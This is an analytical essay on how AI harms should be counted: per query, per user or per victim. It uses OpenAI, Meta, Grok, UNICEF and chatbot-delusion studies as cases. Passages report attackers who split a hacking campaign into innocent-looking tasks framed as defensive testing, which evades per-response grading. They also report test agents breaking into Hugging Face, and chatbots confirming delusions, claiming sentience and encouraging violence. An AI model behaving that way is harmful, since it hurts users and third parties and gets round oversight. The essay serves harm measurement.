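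Suppose a villain will either kill the one hostage in an ordinary box or disfigure all the others, and you can choose which. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would tell you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each of the 26 hostages has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. The expected value for each hostage is then about 9.62 if the villain kills that one person and 9.52 if he disfigures the others, so on Frick's view you should let the person die. Rüger doesn't see why making the boxes opaque should matter. He also points out that the verdict depends on the number of hostages, which looks like the adding up that contractualists wanted to avoid. With 20 hostages instead of 26, the same calculation would spare the person in the ordinary box.

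It would be strange if a developer could change what it owed to anyone by deleting account identifiers from its logs. Yet this could happen if the strength of a user's complaint depends on how likely that user is to be harmed, given what the developer knows. Suppose ten of its 10,000 users are in crisis and receiving harmful responses. If the developer can see which ten, those users have very strong complaints against leaving the system as it is. If it knows only that there are ten, each user's complaint is about a thousandth as strong, and a small convenience for everybody might outweigh it.

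Frick has a partial answer. He thinks that if doctors could identify the doomed children only with a very expensive test, they may give the vaccine without testing, because there are justifiable limits on what anyone must spend to find out. This implies that a developer can't plead ignorance when finding out is cheap. But developers usually strip identifiers to protect privacy, not to save money, so his answer doesn't settle whether they can plead ignorance.

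Other contractualists change the theory. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by what anyone knows, which would presumably give the person in the ordinary box their full complaint even when the boxes are opaque. Rüger would return to an *ex post* approach, based on the complaints people will have in the eventual outcome. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds the objection that Frick's view can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should get compensation. All these philosophers still compare the complaints of individual people, but they disagree about whether an evaluator should report the risks people faced or the harms they suffered.

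Suppose a trapped miner will die without an expensive rescue, and the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 1,000 other miners. Funding the rescue would mean twenty more expected deaths among the 1,000, but none of them has a complaint as strong as the trapped miner's. Frick concedes that here his view "goes too far" and that the much greater loss of life should also count. An evaluator who agrees will want to estimate total harm as well as the risks to individuals, and per-query rates are good for estimating totals.

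### OpenAI's paired figures

Companies rarely publish the same quantity both per user and per message. OpenAI did for three kinds of distress in October 2025 but doesn't seem to have updated the figures since.

| Possible sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
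| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |

The figures count people in apparent distress and the messages that show it. They are not harm rates, because ChatGPT may have responded well to all of those messages.

The two suicide figures are also defined differently. The share of users counts people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide without a plan). The other two pairs appear to use the same definition for users and messages.

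If you know how many messages the average user sends, you can work out how much the signs cluster in particular people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists, reports that 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, or about 25.7 each. Its June count of 2.627 billion messages a day on consumer plans comes to 18.4 billion a week, so the total looks right.

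Suppose that every user sent 25.7 messages and that each message independently had a 0.01% chance of showing signs of psychosis or mania. The share of users with at least one such message would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^25.7 ≈ 0.26%

OpenAI's figure is 0.07%, so the same number of messages must come from fewer people. The average number of flagged messages per flagged user is

share of messages × messages per user / share of users = 0.0001 × 25.7 / 0.0007 ≈ 3.7

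If messages about emotional attachment were flagged independently of one another, 0.77% of users would have at least one, but the reported figure is 0.15%. Flagged users therefore average about 5.1 flagged messages each. The same calculation for suicide gives 8.6, which is too high because the message count includes implicit signs that the user count leaves out.

The figure of 3.7 is rough. OpenAI's 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015% before rounding, and its 0.07% is also rounded, so rounding alone allows a range from 1.7 to 5.9. The calculation also combines usage from July with distress figures from October, and usage per person had been growing. It assumes that OpenAI counted the same kinds of users and messages as Chatterji and colleagues, and that one flagged message is enough to flag a user. Unequal usage matters less. It lowers the predicted share of flagged users under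 independence, but that share would fall to 0.07% only if nearly all messages came from people who each sent tens of thousands a week.

False alarms inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one message in 100,000 at random, the share of messages would rise by 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of the reported 0.01%. The share of users would rise by about 0.026 points, more than a third of the reported 0.07%, because one false alarm is enough to flag a user who sent 25 harmless messages.

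User shares make it easy to estimate how many people are involved, as long as overlapping categories are handled with care. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* described "millions of people" whose messages suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by then, so each of those categories contains about 1.2 million people. The total is between 1.2 million, if the same people are in both categories, and 2.4 million, if nobody is. OpenAI says the categories overlap but doesn't say by how much.

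To calculate a harm rate per user from any of this, an outsider would need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesired responses by 65% in challenging mental health conversations, but it didn't publish the starting rate. The share of users affected might have fallen by much less than 65%. For example, if each user in distress sent four such messages, half of the responses were bad before the update, and each response was independent of the others, the share of these users who received at least one bad response would have fallen from 94% to 54%, a drop of only 43%.

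### Meta's views and Instagram's teenagers

Meta and its critics have had a similar dispute in public. According to *Prevalence*, a Meta page from March 2025, the company counts views of rule-breaking posts instead of the posts themselves because a post might reach a million people or nobody. Meta also assumes that the impact of these posts is proportional to their views, so one teenager who sees ten of them counts the same as ten teenagers who see one each.

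Arturo Bejar led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015 and later consulted for Instagram. Bejar (2023), in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar*, told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta responds to reports of harm by talking about prevalence, which he thinks is far too narrow. He cited an internal survey in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous seven days. Meta's prevalence figures are often a small fraction of 1%, but both numbers could be correct because they measure very different things.

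| | Meta's prevalence | The survey |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A view | A person |
| Time | Each view counts separately | Anything in the last seven days |
| Who judges | Meta's reviewers | The teenager |
| What counts | A violation of Meta's policies | An advance that the teenager didn't want |
| Private messages | Excluded | Not excluded |

The first two differences could account for the whole gap in size. Suppose a teenager views 2,000 posts a week (an invented number). If 0.007% of views show violating content and the views are independent, the teenager has a 13% chance of seeing at least one such post that week.

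Self-reports could make the survey figure too high or too low, since some teenagers will misremember when something happened and others won't want to mention it. Another Meta survey included an answer for people who had seen a problem, but more than seven days ago. According to the *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* on Senator Blumenthal's website, the survey's designers added that option to stop people from reporting older experiences as recent ones.

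The definition of harm probably matters more to Bejar's argument than the unit does. He testified that in his earlier job, well over 90% of the problems people reported didn't technically violate company policy. In half the cases that teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked benign to outsiders. In a 2021 email to Mark Zuckerberg, he wrote that nobody at the company knew how much of the content that people experienced as harassment, racism or misinformation broke the rules.

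Excluding private messages is also a serious problem for this harm, since they are an obvious place for a sexual advance. If Meta reported the share of users who saw violating content, but kept its definitions and its exclusion of private messages, it would probably still miss much of what the teenagers described. The 13% figure is good evidence that prevalence omits something important, but only part of that omission comes from counting views.

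Counting people doesn't prevent denominator mistakes either. Bejar wrote in his email that 24.4% of teenagers had received unwanted advances, but the corrected figure is 13%. Only users who reported a bad experience that week got the survey's detailed questions, so 24.4% was a share of those users. About 51% of Instagram users of all ages reported a bad experience, and 51% of 24.4% is 12.4%, close to the corrected figure.

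Meta doesn't always count views. It reports fake accounts as a percentage of monthly active accounts on Facebook, because it assumes their impact is proportional to their number even if nobody sees them. This measure counts the accounts that might cause harm rather than the people who suffer it, so Meta isn't quite conceding Bejar's point. But Meta already chooses its unit according to how it thinks a harm arises, and for sexual advances towards children there is a good case for using the child as the unit.

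### How long to count for

The share of users affected depends on the length of the period. Bejar remarked that the monthly figure for unwanted advances must be higher than the weekly one. A weekly share of 13% would stay at 13% over four weeks if the same teenagers received them each time, and would reach 43% if each week were independent. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users could correspond to between 0.07% and 3.6% over a year, if the set of users and the weekly rate stay constant. Only someone who can follow accounts from week to week can tell which end of the range is closer.

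Counting affected users over a long period comes closer to what a parent wants to know, but it makes improvements harder to see. If the invented week were repeated for a year, the share of users affected would grow from 1.9% to about 46%. Halving every group's harm rate would cut the weekly share by 47% but the yearly share by only 36%, because many users would still get at least one harmful response during the year. Developers can also make the share look small by choosing a short period, so they should fix the period before seeing the data and preferably publish results for more than one.

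A share of users is hard to interpret without knowing the period it covers. In October 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed a Reuters report that under 2% of teenage ChatGPT users had used it for more than three hours straight (*OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). That would be a lot of teenagers if the figure described a typical day, and far fewer if it covered several months.

### Linking one person's conversations

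An evaluator needs only a few messages from each user to estimate the mean per-user rate. Chatterji and colleagues drew two samples from about 130,000 ChatGPT users, one in proportion to how many messages people sent and another with up to six messages from each person. They were studying what people use ChatGPT for, but the second design would suit a safety evaluation that counts users equally.

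Grading a few messages from each user would not work for estimating the share of users affected. If an evaluator graded six messages from everyone in the invented week, they would find a harmful response for only about 0.6% of users, when the true share is 1.9%. Most of the affected users they missed would be heavy work users, who each have a 9.5% chance of a harmful response among their 1,000 messages but only a 0.06% chance among six. A direct count requires grading nearly everything each person wrote that week.

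Linking each user's messages reduces their privacy. A month of somebody's conversations may identify them even without a name, while a single anonymous message about a divorce reveals little. Chatterji and colleagues reduced the risk by having software remove personal information and classify the messages, so no researcher read them. They also reported nothing about groups of fewer than 100 users. Applying the same rule to a safety evaluation would hide the ten users in crisis.

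Developers already link conversations for other reasons. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", notes that carry context about risk from one conversation to another. OpenAI reported that these notes improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Using linked data to measure harm is a new purpose that users may not have agreed to, but a company with such a system can't dismiss linking altogether.

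The summaries also make it harder to evaluate messages in isolation. If the model's response depends on what somebody wrote last week, an evaluator who replays one conversation without that history may get a different response. Parental alerts may also depend on history. 凤凰网 reports that Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested ChatGPT's teen mode with more than ten accounts and found that only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations triggered an alert to parents. OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect how the safeguards work, since the link between a parent's and a teenager's account can take hours to become active. Either way, a new test account poorly represents a teenager who has been writing to ChatGPT about self-harm for a month.

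### Who or what is a user

The accounts in a log don't correspond exactly to people. Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of users to be somewhat higher than the number of people, because one person may have two email addresses. For people who don't log in, they count browser cookies, so someone who uses a phone and a laptop in the same week counts as two users. If only the phone shows a harmful response, the log has one affected user and one unaffected user, although they are the same person. When a family shares an account, the log counts several people as one user.

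Their analysis of what people write also excludes anyone who gave an age under 18, was logged out, had opted out of training or had been banned. Those exclusions are reasonable for a study of how adults use ChatGPT, but in a safety evaluation they would remove the teenagers whose risk many people most want to know about.

Business customers are harder to count as users. The 700 million users are all on consumer plans, so the figure leaves out companies, universities and everyone who reaches OpenAI's models through another firm's product. Suppose a firm runs a medical advice service for 5,000 patients on a single API account. If the account counts as the user, the mean per-user rate gives all 5,000 patients together the same weight as one person asking for recipes. If each patient counts as a user, OpenAI may not be able to count them, because only the firm knows which patient sent each request.

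With agents, even the firm may not know whom to count as a user. An engineer might give a coding agent one instruction and leave it to work for hours, while it sends the model hundreds of requests and nobody reads the responses. The engineer is the natural person to count, but if the agent deletes a database, it may harm the engineer's employer or customers who have never used the system.

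## The case for counting potential victims

An agent that accidentally deletes customers' data harms people who don't appear in the log. Users who ask for a fake nude of a classmate, a convincing fake email from a bank, working malware or help with a weapon intend to harm someone else. If the system complies, these users have no reason to complain.

User-based measures handle these cases badly, as the example of the image-maker in the invented week showed. Satisfaction ratings would be even worse, because his approval would count in the system's favour and a refusal would count against it.

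The contractualist argument for considering people one by one also applies to non-users, perhaps more strongly. Frick's doctor can justify a small risk to each child because the same child gets the protection. A developer can't justify the risk that way to a woman whose photo a stranger has used the system to turn into a nude image. She bears the risk while the stranger benefits, and she can't protect herself by closing an account. She may gain indirectly from other people's use of AI, for example through a better-run hospital, but that benefit doesn't depend on the system making such images.

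There is also a plain arithmetical reason to count victims:

people harmed = queries × per-query rate × people harmed per harmful response

The first two factors give the number of harmful responses, which query sampling can estimate. The third is the number of victims per harmful response, which can be 1/30 if thirty images all show the same person, or several thousand if a scammer sends one generated email to everyone on a list. This number might well rise with more capable models, since better malware can hit more organisations even if the system writes malware no more often.

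### Three million images

The best-documented case is Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X could ask Grok's account there to alter a photo, and it would post the result publicly. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and users began asking in huge numbers for similar pictures of women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in The New York Times, reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Even if the sexualised share had stayed the same, the number of sexualised images would have grown fourteenfold.

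The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that criticised Meta's prevalence figures, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. With the help of an AI tool, it classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the group's estimates, which imply a total of 4.62 million images:

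12,995 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 3.0 million

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. Sampling error hardly matters for the larger estimate, because it is about 30,000 images either way at 95% confidence. The estimate for children is based on only 101 images, so its 95% range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The estimate for children is also more sensitive to classification errors. If the process had wrongly classified one in 500 of the sexualised adults as a child, those errors would account for about 26 of the 101 images. It is just as possible that the process wrongly classified some children as adults.

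In a separate study, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexualised images of women, or at least 1.8 million in total. Bouchaud had already published a smaller study, *Grok Unleashed*, for the research group AI Forensics, using a slightly earlier sample.

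| | CCDH | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 days from December 29 | 9 days from December 31 | 8 days from December 25 |
| Images analysed | 20,000 | 525,000 | About 20,000 |
| What counted | Sexualised images of anyone | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | At least 1.8 million | None |

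The gap between 65% and 41% is far too large to be sampling error. Some of it arises because the lower figure leaves out men. Bouchaud found that 81% of the people in minimal attire presented as women, and if the same were true of CCDH's images, about 53% of all images would be sexualised images of women. That would explain around half the gap. The rest is presumably because the two groups drew the line between sexual and not sexual in different places, and Conger and colleagues describe their estimate as conservative.

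CCDH defined sexualized images broadly. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, its definition included any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. This would cover a photo of a woman that a stranger had edited to undress her, but also a picture a man requested of himself at the beach. CCDH didn't examine the prompts, so its estimate doesn't separate edited photos of real people from pictures of people who don't exist. CCDH also didn't report how many images lacked the consent of the person shown, as AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) pointed out.

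The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, omits that qualification and describes all three million images as non-consensual. Many surely were, given what users were asking for, but nobody has measured the share.

Both estimates also cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. Conger and colleagues note that Grok's app and website kept generating sexual images in private after X restricted the public account, and neither sample could include those images.

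### From images to people

Neither estimate gives the number of people harmed. Three million images could show three million people once each, or 30,000 people a hundred times each. CCDH's sample included images of Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez and Sweden's deputy prime minister, and some celebrities probably appear in many images. But Conger and colleagues also found women who seemed to be ordinary users of X.

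For comparison, they cite a study of Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos, which at its peak in 2023 hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. There is no good reason to assume the same ratio for Grok's 1.8 million images of women, which would mean they showed about 160,000 women. On the forum, hobbyists made videos of famous people, whereas Grok was a button under everybody's photos. The study mainly shows that researchers can count the people in such a collection if they set out to.

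CCDH's existing sample could narrow the range. Its 12,995 sexualised images form about 84 million pairs, and the number of pairs that show the same person depends on how often people recur in the full collection. The sample should contain about 250 matching pairs if everyone appeared in ten images, and about 2,800 if everyone appeared in a hundred. A few celebrities with thousands of images each would produce many matches and make the total number of people look too small, so the method gives a rough lower bound.

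The researcher would first have to set aside images of invented people. More seriously, finding matches means running face recognition on sexual images of people who never agreed to the images or the matching. Counting victims can therefore intrude on them again, which counting queries avoids. A small, secure study might be worth the intrusion, but routine monitoring would be much harder to defend.

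### Asking potential victims

A survey avoids some of these problems because it starts with people instead of images. UNICEF's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country. In 2024 and 2025, children in nine countries rated how often this had happened in the past year: "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". UNICEF counted every answer other than "never" as a yes.

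The share of children who answered yes ranged from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia and averaged 2% across the countries. Multiplying each country's share by its number of internet-using children gives a total of about 1.1 million children in one year, with each child counted once regardless of how many fake images there are of them.

Large survey totals can rest on few answers. The nine percentages imply that only about 180 of the 9,000 children said yes. Brazil contributes 45% of the estimated 1.1 million, based on roughly 30 children, and Pakistan another 25%, based on about a dozen. If each national survey were a simple random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 850,000 to 1.4 million. Household surveys aren't simple random samples, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. In February, UNICEF's *'Deepfake abuse is abuse'* (2026) gave a figure of at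 least 1.2 million, but it covered 11 countries, so the later, lower figure doesn't show a decline.

UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) states that its findings represent only children who use the internet. This restriction leaves out few victims of most online harms, but it excludes some potential victims of deepfakes, because someone can make a deepfake of a child who has never been online from a photo that a relative posted. UNICEF also warns that children may not know about images of themselves, which would make its figure too low.

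Australian data allow a rough check of UNICEF's estimate. Cubitt, Logos and colleagues (2026), in *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking*, surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of these, 6.4% said that sexual images of them had been shared without their consent before they turned 18. Within that group, 26% said at least one incident had involved AI, which is about 1.7% of everyone surveyed. This is close to UNICEF's 2%, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since the Australian survey covers all of childhood and UNICEF's covers a single year. The Australian question about AI was also broader in including fake voices and the use of chatbots, but it excluded fake images that nobody had shared.

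The Australian victims had a median of two image-sharing incidents each. Counting incidents would therefore overstate the number of victims, and counting images could overstate it further.

The denominator matters here as well. Cubitt and colleagues report that AI was involved for 37.5% of the boys whose images had been shared and 19.7% of the girls, and conclude that AI-facilitated victimisation disproportionately targets boys. But more girls than boys had had images shared at all. As a share of all boys and all girls in the survey, the figures are about 1.9% and 1.5%. With perhaps 18 boys and 13 girls behind them, that difference could easily be chance. (For sexual approaches by adults, the boys' excess remains when the denominator is everyone.)

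Counting official reports is cheaper than running a survey, but it captures far fewer victims. In UNICEF's 21 countries, children reported fewer than 1% of cases of online sexual abuse to the police, a social worker or a helpline. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* covers a British service through which children can report sexual images of themselves. The service received 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The rise could reflect more fakes, greater awareness of the service or both.

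None of these surveys can trace the harm to one AI system. Cubitt and colleagues asked victims on which platform the abuse took place, and 59% named Snapchat, but the images may have been made elsewhere. Victims often have no way of knowing which model the perpetrator used. UNICEF's figure can help people decide how much deepfakes matter in general, but a developer can't use it to find out whether its own last release made things better or worse.

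A developer could count some of its system's victims by keeping digital fingerprints of the images the system makes. When victims report an image to a service they trust, the service could check it against those fingerprints. This would miss unreported images and heavily altered copies, but it would link some victims to the system without asking them to identify it. Dividing the number of matches by the share of victims who report would give a rough total, if this system's victims report about as often as others do.

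### Few accounts, many victims

With cyberattacks, the developer sometimes knows more about the victims. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from and extort at least 17 organisations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. If this attacker had been in the invented week, he would have been one of 10,001 users and could have raised the share of users affected by at most about 0.01 percentage points.

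Three months later, Anthropic reported that a group it believed the Chinese state had sponsored had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. The attackers split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that it was helping with defensive security tests. A grader who saw only one response at a time might have labelled nearly all of them harmless. The per-query rate would then be close to zero for an operation with thirty targets. (Attackers who disguise their requests create further problems for sampling.)

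These reports contain only operations that Anthropic detected, so an evaluator can't calculate a rate from them. They also don't establish who should count as a victim. The count of "seventeen organisations" suits someone who wants to know how far an attacker got, but a patient whose records the attacker stole would presumably want to count patients. An evaluator needs to choose one of these units in advance.

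Some victims are harmed by AI activity outside production traffic. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face wasn't the user in this test, and no sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, however large, could have included the attack.

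### Individual and societal risk

Safety engineers have long had to protect people who live near a hazard but do not use it, such as the neighbours of a chemical plant. They distinguish *individual risk*, the chance that a particular person comes to harm in a year, from *societal risk*, which concerns how often an accident harms many people at once.

The UK Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, set out its approach to individual and societal risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). For members of the public, it treats an individual risk of death as intolerable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For societal risk, it proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

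Suppose 2,000 people live next to one of two plants. Plant A has small accidents that each kill one resident. Plant B is safe in most years but has a small chance of an explosion that kills 100.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of a fatal accident | 1 in 10 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Deaths per accident | 1 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Individual risk of death | 1 in 20,000 a year | 1 in 20,000 a year |
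| Frequency of 50 or more deaths | 0 | 1 in 1,000 a year |

Both plants are within the limit for individual risk, but Plant B's societal risk is five times the proposed limit. Neither the average risk per person nor the expected number of deaths would show the difference.

Engineers display societal risk on an *F–N curve*, which shows for each number N the yearly frequency F(N) of accidents that kill at least N people. Plant A's curve starts at 0.1 and drops to zero after one death. Plant B's starts at 0.001 but stays there up to 100 deaths. Adding up F(1), F(2), F(3) and so on gives the expected deaths per year, which is 0.1 for each plant. The curve therefore shows both the expected deaths and how they are distributed across accidents, but it doesn't show which residents bear the risk, so engineers still need the individual risk.

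An AI evaluation could have an estimand of each kind. The individual one would be the probability that a member of a stated population suffers a stated harm through a stated system within a year. UNICEF's 3% figure for internet-using children in Brazil has this form, except that it covers all AI systems together. Averages can hide differences in risk between people here as well, so the Health and Safety Executive often considers a *hypothetical person* in a fixed relation to the hazard, such as someone who lives beside the plant's fence. For image abuse, the equivalent might be a 15-year-old girl who has public photos and a classmate with the app.

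The societal estimand would be a curve that gives, for every N, the expected number of incidents per year in which the system harms at least N people or organisations. The extortion case would count as one incident at every N up to at least 17.

The curve is harder to apply to AI misuse than to explosions, because it is often unclear where one incident of misuse ends and the next begins. The Grok images could count as one enormous incident, because they all followed from the same product decisions, or as hundreds of thousands of small ones by different users. A single enormous incident would fall at the far right of the curve, and the small ones would fall at the far left. The expected number of victims is the same either way, as long as the evaluator counts each person only once. If the curve is meant to guide a developer, it seems best to group all the harm that one decision by the developer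 could have prevented into one incident, so the Grok images would count as one.

### Who could be a victim, and who would have been one anyway

One objection to counting potential victims is that the group has no natural limit. Anyone could appear in a deepfake, and everyone alive could die from an engineered virus. Dividing by such a large group makes almost any risk look small. If a system caused 8,000 deaths a year and the risk were spread evenly over the world's 8 billion people, each person's annual risk would be 1 in a million, which is on the edge of what the Health and Safety Executive calls broadly acceptable.

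This is a good reason not to rely on individual risk alone for harms that could reach anyone. Evaluators can still count victims, because neither the number of people harmed nor the F–N curve needs a denominator. An evaluator who wants a rate can choose and state a population that someone is responsible for, such as a country's children. Counting users or queries requires similar decisions about what to include, as the exclusions from OpenAI's samples showed.

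Deciding which harms a system caused is harder. Tools for making fake nudes existed before Grok, and someone Grok refused could have used one of them. If V people are harmed through a system and a share q of them would have suffered the same harm without it, the system's marginal effect is V × (1 − q) people. With 1,000 victims and a q of 90%, that is 100 people.

Nobody knows q for Grok, but it was probably well below 1. Image-making jumped fourteenfold within days, and Conger and colleagues report that it fell significantly after X limited the feature to paying users on January 8. Most of these users probably wouldn't otherwise have found a specialist website, paid for it where necessary and posted the result under the woman's own photo. Some displacement is still likely, and after the restriction some image-making may have moved to Grok's own app, where outsiders couldn't see it.

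Suppose ten chatbots would all make a certain image, and anyone refused by one would try the next. Each developer could then truthfully claim a marginal effect of zero, even though chatbots made every image. So there is a good case for publishing V, the number of people harmed through the system, and keeping the marginal estimate for decisions that depend on it, such as whether a restriction by one company alone would help. V is also easier to check, since it doesn't require a guess about what users would have done without the system.

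Some of the 23,000 images of children may show children who don't exist, and a count of identifiable victims would put the harm from those images at zero. UNICEF argues that such images still normalise the sexualisation of children, increase demand for abuse material and make it harder for the police to find real children who need help. If that's right, the images do have victims, but nobody could trace a given victim back to a given image, so an evaluator who counts people would have to report the number of such images separately.

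## How far averages hide harm concentrated in a few people

A count of victims treats someone harmed once the same as someone harmed every week. A per-query rate doesn't show whether 1,000 harmful responses went to 1,000 people or to 10 people who got 100 each.

Someone who cares only about total harm should still care how harmful replies are spread across people, because the spread can change the total. One reply that confirms a man's belief that his neighbours are spying on him may do little harm, but after a hundred he might lose his job. With instructions for a lethal dose, the first reply may kill and the next 99 to the same person add almost nothing, so a hundred such replies would do far more harm if they went to a hundred different people.

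Contractualists object to concentrating harm in a few people even when the total is the same, because those few then have much stronger complaints. Whether or not evaluators share this objection, they need to know how concentrated the harm is. There is little published evidence on this for AI. OpenAI's user figures suggest that signs of distress cluster in particular people, but they don't measure harm.

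### 1.5 million conversations, but no people

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had Anthropic's models rate 1.5 million conversations held on Claude.ai, the company's consumer chatbot, between December 12 and 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with moral judgments that aren't really their own, or with actions against their values. The most common severe problem was potential "reality distortion", where Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up. It appeared at the severe level in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis.

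The word "potential" matters because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a likely lower bound. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, and moderate and severe are one level apart.

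The rates varied a lot by topic. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was below 1%. These rates include moderate cases, so they aren't comparable with the 0.076%. An average over all traffic is therefore a poor guide to the risk in a conversation about somebody's marriage.

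A breakdown by topic doesn't show how harm is spread across people. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they can't tell whether the 1,140 severe conversations came from 1,140 people or from a hundred. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion. Over a year, that could mean 76,000 people who have such a conversation every day, or nearly 28 million people who each have one. They argue that repeated episodes compound, since someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation shaped by it. If so, the 76,000 people would be much worse off than any of the 28 million.

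Counting conversations also hides some of the concentration of harm within them, because each counts once whether it has one exchange or 200. Many of the severe conversations had dozens of exchanges.

Asking users wouldn't solve the problem, because in a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

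Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied far fewer people in much more depth. They collected 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots or whose families reported it. Many of the 19 came from a support group. An AI model labelled each message using a list of 28 features. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs.

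Both percentages are averages that count each participant once, although one participant supplied 31% of all the messages and two supplied 48%. If chatbots wrote about half of the messages, about 23% of chatbot messages expressed romantic interest in the user, compared with an average of 9.1% across participants. Even among 19 people, counting messages instead of participants changes the figure by a factor of about 2.5.

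The most alarming results probably describe very few people. Chatbots encouraged violence in a third of the cases where a user voiced violent thoughts, but there were only 82 such messages, and only two participants sent five or more. The labels are also questionable. When human raters checked ten messages that the model had labelled as facilitating violence, a majority agreed with the label on only three.

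This sample can't show how common delusional spirals are. Everyone in it had reported harm, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions, so the share of participants with delusions is 100% by design.

It can show how a spiral develops. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same stage. These patterns might make good warning signs, but that is hard to judge without knowing how often they occur among people who come to no harm.

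A comparison group would help show whether a chatbot's claims of sentience are a warning sign of harm. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed or implied sentience at least five times. Suppose researchers also found 190 people who used chatbots just as heavily without coming to harm, and 95 of them had seen at least five such claims. The odds of having seen that many would be 18 to 1 among the harmed and 1 to 1 among the others, an odds ratio of 18. If the harm is rare, people who saw that many claims would be roughly 18 times as likely to be harmed as people who didn't. But if 180 of the 190 had seen that many, the odds would be 18 to 1 in both groups, and the claims would be useless as a warning sign.

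When researchers compare harmed users with unharmed ones, the two groups need similar amounts of use, because someone who has exchanged 20,000 messages has had more chances to see any given chatbot behavior. The comparison still wouldn't show that a chatbot's claims of sentience cause delusions, since a deluded user may have prompted those claims. It also wouldn't show how common the harm is, because the researchers decide how many unharmed people to include.

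Measuring prevalence would require looking for harmed users in a random sample of accounts. The 28 features can't identify those users on their own. Moore and colleagues suggest using the features to flag conversations for review, but warn that they don't separate delusional logs from ordinary ones.

### When the grader doesn't know the user

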